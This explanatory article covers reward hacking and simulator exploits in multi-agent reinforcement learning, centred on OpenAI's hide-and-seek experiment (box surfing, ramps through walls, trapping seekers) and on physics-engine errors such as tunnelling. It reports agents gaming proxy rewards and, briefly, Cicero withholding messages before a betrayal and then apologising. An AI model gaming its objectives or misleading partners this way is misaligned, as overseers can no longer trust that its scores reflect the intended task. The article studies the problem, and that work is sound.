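# Emergent exploits in multi-agent simulation: box surfing, physics glitches and unintended team strategies

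## What counts as an exploit when several agents learn in a simulator?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error training of several software agents whose actions affect one another's results. Researchers have used it for board games, team video games and groups of robots. They run most of the training in simulators, where a thousand crashes cost nothing and time can pass faster than it does outside. Agents that learn this way often win by means nobody planned. They lean on errors in the simulated physics, or collect points without doing the job the points stood for, or beat an opponent through some oddity in that opponent's behaviour. An exploit is behaviour of this sort: it raises an agent's measured reward in a way the designer did not intend. (Much of the literature says "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" and means roughly the same thing.)

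### One agent learning

Suppose a simulated drone has to land on a pad. Many times per simulated second, it receives an observation (its position, its speed and the direction of the pad) and picks an action (how fast to spin each rotor). The learned rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and these days it is usually a neural network. After each action, a program called the physics engine computes the drone's motion and any contact over one small time step. The drone then receives a reward, which is a number such as 1 for touching the pad and 0 otherwise. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the drone touches the pad, crashes or runs out of time. Training may take millions of episodes.

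At first the policy acts more or less at random. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which tended to come before high reward become more likely. More exactly, it tries to raise the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so early reward counts for more than late reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The discount depends only on the number of steps. If the designer wants a drone to land gently but rewards any contact with the pad, the drone will probably learn to hit the pad hard, because that is quicker.

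When the reward arrives only at the end, a random policy may also never reach the pad and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate steps, such as a small amount for every metre closer to the pad. This makes the task learnable, but the agent is then trained on a stand-in for the real goal. In a 2021 competition on NetHack, an old dungeon game that agents almost never win, the usual training signal was the game score. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

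### Several agents learning

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) credits to work by Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994, among others. It has these parts:

- agents $i = 1, \dots, n$, each with its own policy $\pi_i$;
- a state $s$, meaning everything the simulator keeps track of (each agent usually observes only some of it);
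- a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one action from each agent;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R_i(s, a, s')$ for each agent.

Agent $i$ maximises its own expected return given the policies of all the others, which the notation bundles together as $\pi_{-i}$:

$$\max_{\pi_i} \; J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

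A policy that reaches this maximum is a best response to the other agents' policies. If every agent's policy is a best response, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium. When all the $R_i$ are identical, the agents share a team reward, which each receives regardless of who earned it. Two agents are in pure competition when $R_1 = -R_2$, because one's gain is the other's equal loss.

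If every policy but one stays fixed, the other agents are part of the environment for the agent that is still learning, and the transition function $P$ includes their behavior along with gravity and friction. To the learner, an opponent's blind spot and a bug in the collision code are the same kind of thing, a regularity it can use to increase its reward.

In practice the other policies do not stay fixed, because the other agents are learning too. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with a solitaire game on a Go board. One player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Each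 side's improvement gives the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues named the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum, a curriculum that learning agents create for one another without a teacher.

The usual way to produce one is self-play, in which agents train against current or past copies of themselves. The opponent is always about the right strength, and an agent's next version learns to take advantage of whatever mistakes the agent makes. This does not guarantee progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the agents can cycle through the same three strategies forever, and an agent can forget how to beat its old versions and start losing to them again. Leibo and colleagues note that this is why successful self-play systems generally train against a large and varied set of older policies.

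An autocurriculum can also lead to exploits, because competing learners keep pushing each other out of decent solutions where a lone learner could settle, and into situations the designer may never have tested. This is how the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment came to ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") after the hiders had locked the ramps.

### Three kinds of exploit

Exploits differ in where the weakness lies. The examples are invented.

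- A reward exploit uses a gap between what the reward pays for and what the designer wanted. A delivery drone that earns a point for each parcel it picks up drops the same parcel and picks it up again.
- An environment exploit uses an error or omission in the simulator's physics, rules or surrounding software. A drone flies through a wall because, at full speed, it is in front of the wall at one time step and behind it at the next.
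- An opponent exploit wins through a weakness in another agent's learned policy, and not through skill at the task. A fleeing drone flies a tight corkscrew that its pursuer never met in training, and the pursuer flies into the ground.

The distinction between exploits of the reward and exploits of the environment is not sharp, because a designer can often prevent the same behaviour by changing either one. To stop agents from repeatedly lifting the same parcel for reward, she can reward only deliveries (a change to the reward) or make a dropped parcel impossible to lift again (a change to the environment). To stop them from flying through the wall, she can shorten the time steps or penalise being on the wrong side. Dharna and colleagues describe a real case from a StarCraft II benchmark, in which agents learned to leave the zone where their own policies had control, so that the game's built-in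 AI took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behaviour would have counted as an exploit of the reward if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

So the label partly reflects which repair somebody chose. It is still useful, mostly for predicting what happens when a policy leaves the simulator. The parcel trick works just as well in a real warehouse, while a trick with walls that depends on the simulator's time steps does not. This difference is easy to overstate, though. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that the problem is less the simulator bug than the designers' false assumption about the domain, and that designers make false assumptions about real systems too. Their example is a traffic optimiser whose designers never considered that the routing software might have security holes.

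The boundary of opponent exploits is also unclear, because playing well consists mostly of punishing an opponent's mistakes, and self-play depends on this. A behaviour counts as an opponent exploit if it relies on a particular weakness in what the opponent learned and stops working against opponents without that weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One player, bred by simulated evolution, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Most of those opponents were ordinary search programs with no learned policy, so by the definitions above this was an environment exploit, even though it looks like an opponent exploit.

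### Relative to whose intention?

The training algorithm compares returns, which don't show how the agent obtained them, so it can't distinguish an exploit from an intended solution. Krakovna and colleagues contrast two solutions found this way. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In the other, the Go program AlphaGo was playing its second game against Lee Sedol when it made "Move 37", a move that Go players took for a mistake but that turned out to be pivotal to its win. Both solutions scored well and surprised experts, but only AlphaGo's achieved what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

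Almost everybody would agree on whether those two cases are exploits, but other cases are harder. Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, was designed to keep its messages consistent with its plans, and a filter dropped messages likely to hurt its position. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, every honest message failed the filter, so it sent nothing. In the next round it often opened with an apology for missing the ally's message. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, described this to Dharna and colleagues, who treat it partly as strategic innovation and partly as a safety concern. Whether it is an exploit depends on whether the designers wanted an honest negotiator or only one that does not announce false plans, and they may not have decided which before they saw the behaviour.

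### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be the expected return under the reward the designer really cares about and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ the expected return under the reward the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

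$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises to 1 while its true return falls to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no switch can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, at least as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not.

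Even that safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random some of the time. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. One that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks it above the first robot and the true reward ranks it below. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This follows because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two non-constant linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some change in those frequencies always raises one and lowers the other.

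This is less damning than it sounds, because the definition requires only that a bad switch between policies exist somewhere, not that training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

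The definition by Skalse and colleagues also extends to several agents, but it is relative to a given environment, and each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies. A proxy that is safe with one set of teammates can therefore become hackable when the teammates change, even if the reward stays the same. Opponent exploits also fit the definition if the proxy is "beats the opponents in training" and the true objective is "beats opponents in general".

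Reward hacking is hard to spot during training by watching only the score. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the proxy and true reward first rise together, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing.

### Where the cases come from

Much of what people know about exploits comes from anecdotes, because a researcher who finds agents abusing a bug usually fixes it, reruns the experiment and publishes the clean result, leaving the bug as a story to tell at conferences. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues collected such stories by writing to the mailing lists of digital evolution, a field that breeds and mutates candidate programs. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, from August 2026, covers machine learning more widely and has 26 accounts,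 including 16 new ones told first-hand by the scientists involved. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020.

Adding these numbers together would count some cases more than once. For example, a racing boat that circles forever to hit the same targets appears in both of the last two collections. The collections also have contributors in common, with Lehman and Clune working on the first two and Krakovna on the last two.

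The stories were also strongly and openly selected. The call for the 2026 collection asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and its organisers approached researchers who they thought had one. Nobody submitted training runs in which the agents behaved as intended. Dull exploits are probably missing too, and unnoticed ones necessarily are, so the collection could overstate or understate how common exploits are. Collections like these show that a behaviour happens, and often how, but they cannot give a rate. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI, but this is the impression of experienced people, which has some value, and not a result of the collection.

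Reports that give hacking as a share of the settings tested are rarer. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. This is not a base rate for ordinary projects, because Pan and colleagues built the proxies to study the problem.

Even fewer cases are documented for multi-agent training. Dharna and colleagues classify twelve cases as reward hacking. Four of these come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, including two from the same StarCraft benchmark.

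## What did the agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment do?

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained small teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena of boxes, ramps and walls. The reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that six strategies appeared in turn over several hundred million episodes, each countering the one before. The team had more or less expected the early strategies, but did not expect seekers to climb onto boxes and ride them across the arena.

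### The game

The arena ran in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research. Each episode had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. The simulator placed fixed walls and rooms at random. An episode lasted 240 time steps. The first 96 steps (40%) were a preparation phase, in which the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward.

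The agents were spheres. In any time step, an agent could push itself across the floor, turn, grab an object, and lock an object. Grabbing tied the agent to the nearest object until it let go. Locking fixed an object in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it. Both actions worked only on objects close to and in front of the agent. Each agent observed the positions and velocities of everything in clear view within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and 30 range sensors measured distances all around it.

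After the preparation phase, every hider received +1 on each step if all hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. Agents received no reward for touching a box or climbing a ramp. Rewards were therefore shared within each team and, apart from the boundary penalty, zero-sum between teams. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward of 1 on the first step after preparation was worth $0.998^{96} \approx 0.83$ at the start of the episode. Agents could therefore still benefit from building something during the preparation phase.

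A single neural network controlled all the agents, both hiders and seekers, and took the agent's team as one of its inputs. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Baker and colleagues trained the network by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. When they gave each agent its own network instead, all six strategies still appeared, but training took more episodes.

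### Six strategies

At first the seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders started building forts during the preparation phase. They pushed boxes together or against a wall, locked them in place and sat inside, where the seekers could not see or reach them.

After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders countered this after only about 10 million more by taking the ramps to the edge of the arena, locking them there and building the fort somewhere else.

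Baker and colleagues thought that this ramp defence would be the last strategy, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. The interviews in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* also indicate that none of the first four strategies surprised the team, who suspected that training had run its course. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to surf on boxes. The hiders eventually responded, after 458 million episodes according to Quanta Magazine, by locking all the boxes as well as the ramps before they built their fort.

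Box surfing came some 270 million episodes after ramp defence, probably because seekers get no reward from it until they complete a long chain of correct actions, which random variation rarely produces. The defence against surfing took another 70 or 80 million episodes, even though the hiders already locked boxes, probably because locking all of them takes time. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, and suspect that teams of one or two hiders often could not lock every box before the seekers were released.

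The reward curve was therefore also a poor guide to what the agents were doing. A new skill on one side can coincide with a rising, flat or falling reward, depending on what the other side does. The researchers therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked at the end of each phase, and watched the episodes.

Baker and colleagues also report a division of labour among the hiders. Teammates often brought separate boxes to the building site, and in a simpler version of the arena one hider dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to another who was fetching the ramp. When defending against surfing, teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. These figures are weaker evidence of coordination than the video clips, because two hiders who ignored each other and locked whatever was nearest would also lock more boxes than one.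 Three hiders also locked far fewer than three times as many boxes as one, no doubt partly because there were at most nine boxes.

### How box surfing works

The trick goes like this:

1. The hiders have locked both ramps. A lock stops a ramp from moving, but an agent can still climb it.
2. A seeker grabs an unlocked box and drags it next to one of the locked ramps. The boxes are too tall to climb from the floor.
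3. The seeker goes up the ramp and onto the box.
4. While standing on the box, it grabs the box, which ties the two together, and pushes itself forward.
5. The box slides along with the seeker on top. At the fort, the seeker jumps in.

A person could not do step 4. If someone standing on a crate pulls on it, their feet push it back with equal force, so the crate stays where it is. To move it, they would need to push against something else, such as the floor. The agents could do it because their move action applied a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. Once an agent had tied itself to a box, that force moved both.

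So the physics engine correctly handled the forces it received. The people who designed the agents' movement left out a rule that an agent can push itself only while it is touching the floor. OpenAI's blog post on the experiment attributes surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism".

The force behind box surfing came from the game's own rules, but retellings often blur the difference between those rules and the physics engine. *Ready or Not*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the agents as "hacking the game world's physics". Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, although they quote OpenAI's explanation a few lines later. The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove the behaviour, because a more accurate physics engine would not have changed it.

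It is less clear whether box surfing was unwelcome. Baker and colleagues list it in their closing discussion among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid, but they also count it as the fifth of their six stages, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting when it happened. By the definition used here, it is an environment exploit but not a reward exploit, because the reward was for finding hiders and a surfing seeker does find them. Two of the six stages in the paper's main result, surfing and the defence against it, depend on a gap in the movement rules. Without that gap, the agents would probably have stopped at four stages, as the researchers had predicted.

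### Running away, ramps through walls and launches

Besides the published strategies, OpenAI's post included short clips of other surprising behaviors, which Packt Hub listed in a news summary at the time.

Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes learned to take a box and run away with it. They had a head start, the box blocked the seekers' view, and the floor never ended. According to the Packt Hub summary, this happened only in rare cases. Dharna and colleagues, however, write that the hiders used a wall as the shield and always won. They add that the researchers responded by putting walls around the arena and adding a penalty to the reward.

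Hiders also found a way to remove ramps from the arena. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and ended up outside. This served the same purpose as locking the ramps at the edge but was more thorough, because seekers could not reach a ramp outside the arena to surf from it.

Seekers could also use a ramp to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with the ramp at the right angle.

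Endless running and box surfing were both possible because the designers had left something out of the simulated world, a boundary in the first case and the need for a foothold in the second. The simulator computed both correctly. The ramps that went through walls were different, because the designers had included a wall and the engine failed to keep a solid object on one side of it. OpenAI describes this as an abuse of MuJoCo's contact physics, the part of the engine that calculates how touching objects push on each other. The upward launch was probably a similar error, in which the engine returned too large a push when ramp, wall and agent were squeezed together, but the description is too brief to confirm this.

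Baker and colleagues mention these other tricks in a single sentence of the paper and don't report a frequency, a training curve or the number of runs in which each appeared. They document box surfing much better, with behavioural statistics from three independent training runs.

### When the prize was food

The appendix of the paper contains several variants of the game, and one of them produced an exploit at least as striking as surfing.

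Two of the variants gave hiders an additional reward for eating food while all of them were hidden. In one, five food pellets lay in the centre of the arena, and the hiders learned to build their fort around them, as the researchers had hoped. In a harder version, the food vanished when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so the fort had to enclose the whole square. The hiders learned to build such a fort after about $4.5 \times 10^{10}$ samples of experience when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, and after a third as many samples when they were a sixth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders gave up on the food and built a small fort for themselves.

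The food protection game involved no hiding. It had 50 pellets spread over a large central area, two seekers, three hiders and seven elongated boxes. Whenever a seeker collected a pellet, each seeker received a reward of +3 and the hiders received −3. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and only the seekers could move for the last 60. After the preparation phase, the hiders also received a penalty of 1 for being too close to the outer walls. Baker and colleagues hoped this would lead to very large forts covering as much of the food as possible.

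After about $7 \times 10^{10}$ samples, the hiders learned to trap the seekers instead of building a fort. During the preparation phase, they walked up to the frozen seekers, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed, while the third followed at a distance and then quickly brought up a box, leaving its teammates room to get out. They used two elongated boxes to make sure the seekers could not escape.

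The designers had stopped the two seekers from acting but had not fixed their bodies to the floor, so the hiders could move them like any other movable object. This is a mild environment exploit by the definition used here. The hiders' task was to keep the seekers away from food, and they achieved this by locking the seekers up instead of building the structures that the researchers wanted to see.

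What happened when the researchers changed the penalty for being near the walls is more informative:

| Boundary penalty for hiders | Samples until the trick appeared | Form of the trick |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ | One hider stays in the corner with the trapped seekers |
| After the preparation phase only | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | All the hiders get out before the trap closes |
| Throughout the episode | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | Hiders stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box |

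Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed and changed the details of the trapping, but never eliminated it. In the last version, the hiders used a box as a pole to avoid the penalised area, which is arguably the most sophisticated tool use in the paper. The penalty was meant to keep hiders near the food, not to prevent trapping. A penalty for moving a seeker, or a seeker that could not be moved, might well have ended the trapping.

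### What the progression depended on

The later strategies appeared in only some set-ups, and the conditions in which they did not appear give some indication of when agents find gaps in a simulator.

One condition for these strategies was large-scale training. The standard network was small by today's standards, with 1.6 million parameters, but it took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, over 34 hours to reach ramp defence. (The approximate stage timings add up to 110 million episodes, so they are only a rough guide.) The batch size, the amount of experience the algorithm averages over for each adjustment of the network, was 64,000 chunks of ten steps. Halving it slowed training but barely changed the number of episodes required. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence within the episodes that OpenAI had allotted, so a laboratory with a smaller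 budget could have run the same arena without discovering box surfing.

Training also used a second network, the value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Actions that turn out better than its prediction become more likely. Baker and colleagues gave this network information about the entire arena, including everything hidden from the agent whose reward it was predicting. The network is used only during training. When they limited its input to what the agent itself could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond ramp use. A plausible reason is that a hider inside a fort cannot see where the seekers are, so a value function with the same limited information cannot reliably distinguish a good fort from a lucky escape.

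Even small changes, such as altering the minimum number of elongated boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase how much experience the agents needed.

Then there was variety in the arena. Baker and colleagues removed random variation step by step while keeping the batch size constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
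|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that randomisation helps new strategies emerge, but the table supports this less than it appears to. Fixing the team size, the number of boxes and their shapes eliminated no stages as long as there were walls. The big losses came from removing the walls, which makes the arena less varied but also makes the task harder. An interior wall can serve as one side of a fort. In an open arena, a lone hider has to close off every side itself in 96 steps, and in two of the two-stage settings the hiders instead ran around holding boxes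 as shields. Without forts, the seekers have no use for ramps, so the hiders have no ramp use to defend against. The missing stages could therefore result from the missing walls and have little to do with randomness.

The table also shows that box surfing does not need teams, since it appeared with one hider against one seeker. Engineers often vary a simulator's properties so that policies cannot depend on its quirks. Randomisation did not prevent box surfing because the rule about how agents push themselves was the same in every arena.

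### Comparison with curiosity

Like competition, intrinsic motivation can lead agents to do things they aren't directly rewarded for. It means rewarding an agent for encountering something new. Baker and colleagues put agents with this kind of reward in the same kind of arena to find out whether they would also learn to use the objects.

The simplest method counts how often the agent has been in each state $S$ and pays it

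$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}},$$

where $N(S)$ is the count. A first visit earns 0.1 and a hundredth visit 0.01. Everything then depends on what counts as a state. When a state was just the position of the boxes on the floor, the agent learned to get around and moved boxes a great deal. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, box movement dropped sharply. This makes sense, because with so many quantities in the state almost any twitch leads to a new one, and there is no need to go and push a box. A more elaborate method, random network distillation, pays the agent when one network fails to predict another network's output for the current state. It did slightly better than counting on the full observations.

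Baker and colleagues argue from this that curiosity requires a designer to choose the interesting quantities by hand, while competition does not. That seems right up to a point, but distance moved is a crude measure of meaningful behaviour, and the claim that hide-and-seek leads to more "human-relevant" skills rests mainly on watching the agents. Hide-and-seek's designers also made many choices that steered the outcome, including the preparation phase, the team locks and the number of long boxes.

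OpenAI also tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks in the same physics by continuing to train the hide-and-seek network on each. It did somewhat better than a curiosity-trained network and an untrained one on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. The curiosity-trained network did slightly better on a task that tested whether the agent could keep count of boxes after they disappeared from view. The fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, resembled fort building as closely as any of them, but the hide-and-seek network learned it slightly more slowly than the untrained one, despite hundreds of millions of episodes of hide-and-seek training.

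That last result is a reason to be cautious about saying that the agents understood how to use tools. They could build forts in the game where they had learned to do so, but their skills did not readily transfer to other tasks. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether the underlying knowledge was organised as it is in humans. Outside researchers were split on the work's value. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense doubted that it was useful and saw no groundbreaking methods in it. The OpenAI team itself stresses that standard algorithms were enough.

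### What others have reproduced

OpenAI released the code for its environments. Several groups have since trained agents on versions of the game, mostly to show that their own training methods are faster.

The closest reproduction is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for running reinforcement learning across very large computer clusters. Mei and colleagues used the same environment, network and training settings as OpenAI, and they reproduced running and chasing, forts, ramp use and ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI. Doubling the area of the arena almost doubled the training time on the same hardware. Their largest runs used more than 15,000 processor cores. They measured training time until ramp defence appeared, and they describe the original experiment as having four stages.

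Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used a simpler arena with a single room in one corner. Their method often starts an episode partway through, in a situation where the agents are currently learning fast, such as when a hider is already near the box. It reached the same four stages with half as much experience as ordinary self-play needed. Surfing was unlikely there because the arena had only one box, which the hiders needed to block the door.

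*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) removed the opponent's learning. One seeker had to use a ramp to get into a room where the hider never moved. After 25 million time steps, the seeker succeeded 99.7% of the time. In OpenAI's experiment, seekers first used ramps after about 100 million episodes, or 24 billion steps. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast shows how much of the original training went into making ramps worth using. Yi Wu, a co-author of the original paper, is also an author of all three of these projects, so they were not fully independent of OpenAI's.

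A looser attempt, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), gave the agents the ability to fly. This would have made ramps pointless, so the arena had doors and windows that hiders could block with movable props. The agents learned to chase and to shut themselves in. But the hiders received a reward for closing each opening, so the experiment does not show that sheltering emerges from hiding alone. The paper's main comparison, 2.3 million steps for learning to shelter against "25 million steps" for OpenAI, is also wrong because OpenAI's figure was 25 million episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps.

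None of these four projects reports box surfing. They stopped at an earlier stage or used arenas where surfing had little or no chance to arise, so they do not count as failed replications. The published evidence for surfing therefore comes from one laboratory. That evidence looks solid, because the fifth and sixth stages appeared in the standard runs, in runs with separate networks for each agent, and in runs with one agent on each side.

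The most recent study to return to the game, *AgentGarten* (2026), used a foundation model, a large network already trained on material from the web, to play one hider against one seeker. The agents saw the arena as video, acted by writing short Python programs, and wrote notes for the next round after every five episodes. The hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4, and the seekers were using ramps by round 10, which is at most 50 episodes. According to the report, this should not be read as a ratio of learning speeds, because the model already knew what ramps and walls were, while OpenAI's agents began with random networks. Box surfing is not among the behaviours the report highlights, all of which a person might try: a hider rebuilding cover, a seeker carrying a ramp to a wall, and a seeker moving the ramp closer after a jump fell short.

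## How do agents gain from errors in simulated physics?

A physics engine approximates how bodies move, and the approximation is wrong in places. Most of these errors do no harm because ordinary simulations never reach them, but a learning agent tries millions of variations and keeps whatever raises its reward. Hide-and-seek agents probably learned to get ramps through walls this way. The engines' manuals describe many of these weaknesses.

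### One time step

MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the engine's manual that covers its mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $v$ holds the velocities of all the moving parts and $M$ their inertia. The term $c$ covers gravity and the forces that come from rotation, $\tau$ the forces from motors, springs and air, and $f$ the contact forces, which $J^T$ converts into forces on the moving parts. In each time step of length $h$, the engine does roughly the following:

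1. It computes where every body is.
2. It lists the pairs of bodies that touch or overlap.
3. It adds up the forces from motors, springs, gravity and air.
4. It solves for the contact forces $f$ that keep touching bodies more or less apart.
5. It moves everything forward by $h$.

The last step also introduces an error, because forces change during $h$ and the engine can only approximate that change. The crudest method, explicit Euler, holds velocity and acceleration constant for the whole step. For a weight bouncing on a spring at $\omega$ radians per second, this multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at every step. With $\omega = 10$ and $h = 0.01$ s, the weight gains 1% per step and doubles its energy in 0.7 seconds, although no external force is pushing it. The gain per step grows with the square of the frequency, so fast vibrations gain energy most quickly.

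MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler. Its simplest option updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position, which removes the steady energy gain in this example. Energy gain is harder to prevent in fast-spinning bodies. MuJoCo's manual warns that a free body with uneven inertia can gain energy as it spins if the engine treats the rotational forces too simply. The integrator it recommends corrects for this in a drone modelled as one rigid block, but not in one with separately jointed rotors.

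If the simulation becomes too unstable, MuJoCo resets it and raises a warning. An agent that is about to lose could in principle avoid losing by destabilizing the simulation, unless the training code counts a reset as a loss.

### Passing through a wall

MuJoCo looks for contacts at particular instants, not along the path between them. As an illustration, take a very small body flying at 15 m/s with a time step of 0.02 s. It moves

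$$15 \times 0.02 = 0.30 \text{ m}$$

per step. A wall 0.2 m thick fits between two successive positions, and if it happens to fall there, the engine never lists a contact. Engineers call this tunnelling. If the body starts at a random distance, it skips the wall one time in three and ends up inside it otherwise. A success rate of one in three is easy for random exploration to find, and a policy that controls its own speed could learn to improve on it.

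Larger bodies are less likely to pass through an obstacle undetected, because any overlap counts as a contact. A drone 0.1 m wide would have to move more than 0.3 m in one step, which it just fails to do at 15 m/s but can sometimes do at 20 m/s. Shortening the step to 0.002 s cuts the movement at 15 m/s to 3 cm but requires ten times as many steps. The manual calls the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust.

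The alternative is continuous collision detection, which also checks the path between two positions. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains how this works in PhysX, the company's physics engine. Users must enable it for the scene, the pair of objects and the individual body. By default, it moves a fast body to its first impact and discards the rest of that body's time step. Very thin objects can lose so much time this way that they and everything near them visibly lag behind the rest of the simulation.

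Another version, speculative detection, enlarges the region in which the engine looks for contacts according to the body's speed. The manual of Unity, a popular game engine, recommends it as less computationally demanding than checking the whole path. It can still miss a wall if a collision flings the body through it within the same step, and it can also produce contacts that don't exist. In an example from Unity, a sphere that should travel straight ahead jumps into the air because the engine treats a badly computed contact as a ramp. A designer who turns on speculative detection to stop agents going through walls may therefore give them a new way to jump.

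### Overlap and stored energy

Contact errors also occur at low speeds, because many engines let bodies sink into each other slightly. MuJoCo does this on purpose, because forbidding all overlap while also computing friction creates problems that are very hard to solve exactly in the worst case. Allowing a little overlap gives a problem with a single solution that standard methods find quickly. MuJoCo's developers also argue that soft contact is more realistic, since all real materials deform. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes the same approach in a newer simulator, which allows small violations to stay stable at large time steps.

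For a single contact, the resulting acceleration is roughly

$$a = d\,(-b\,v - k\,r) + (1-d)\,a_{\text{free}}$$

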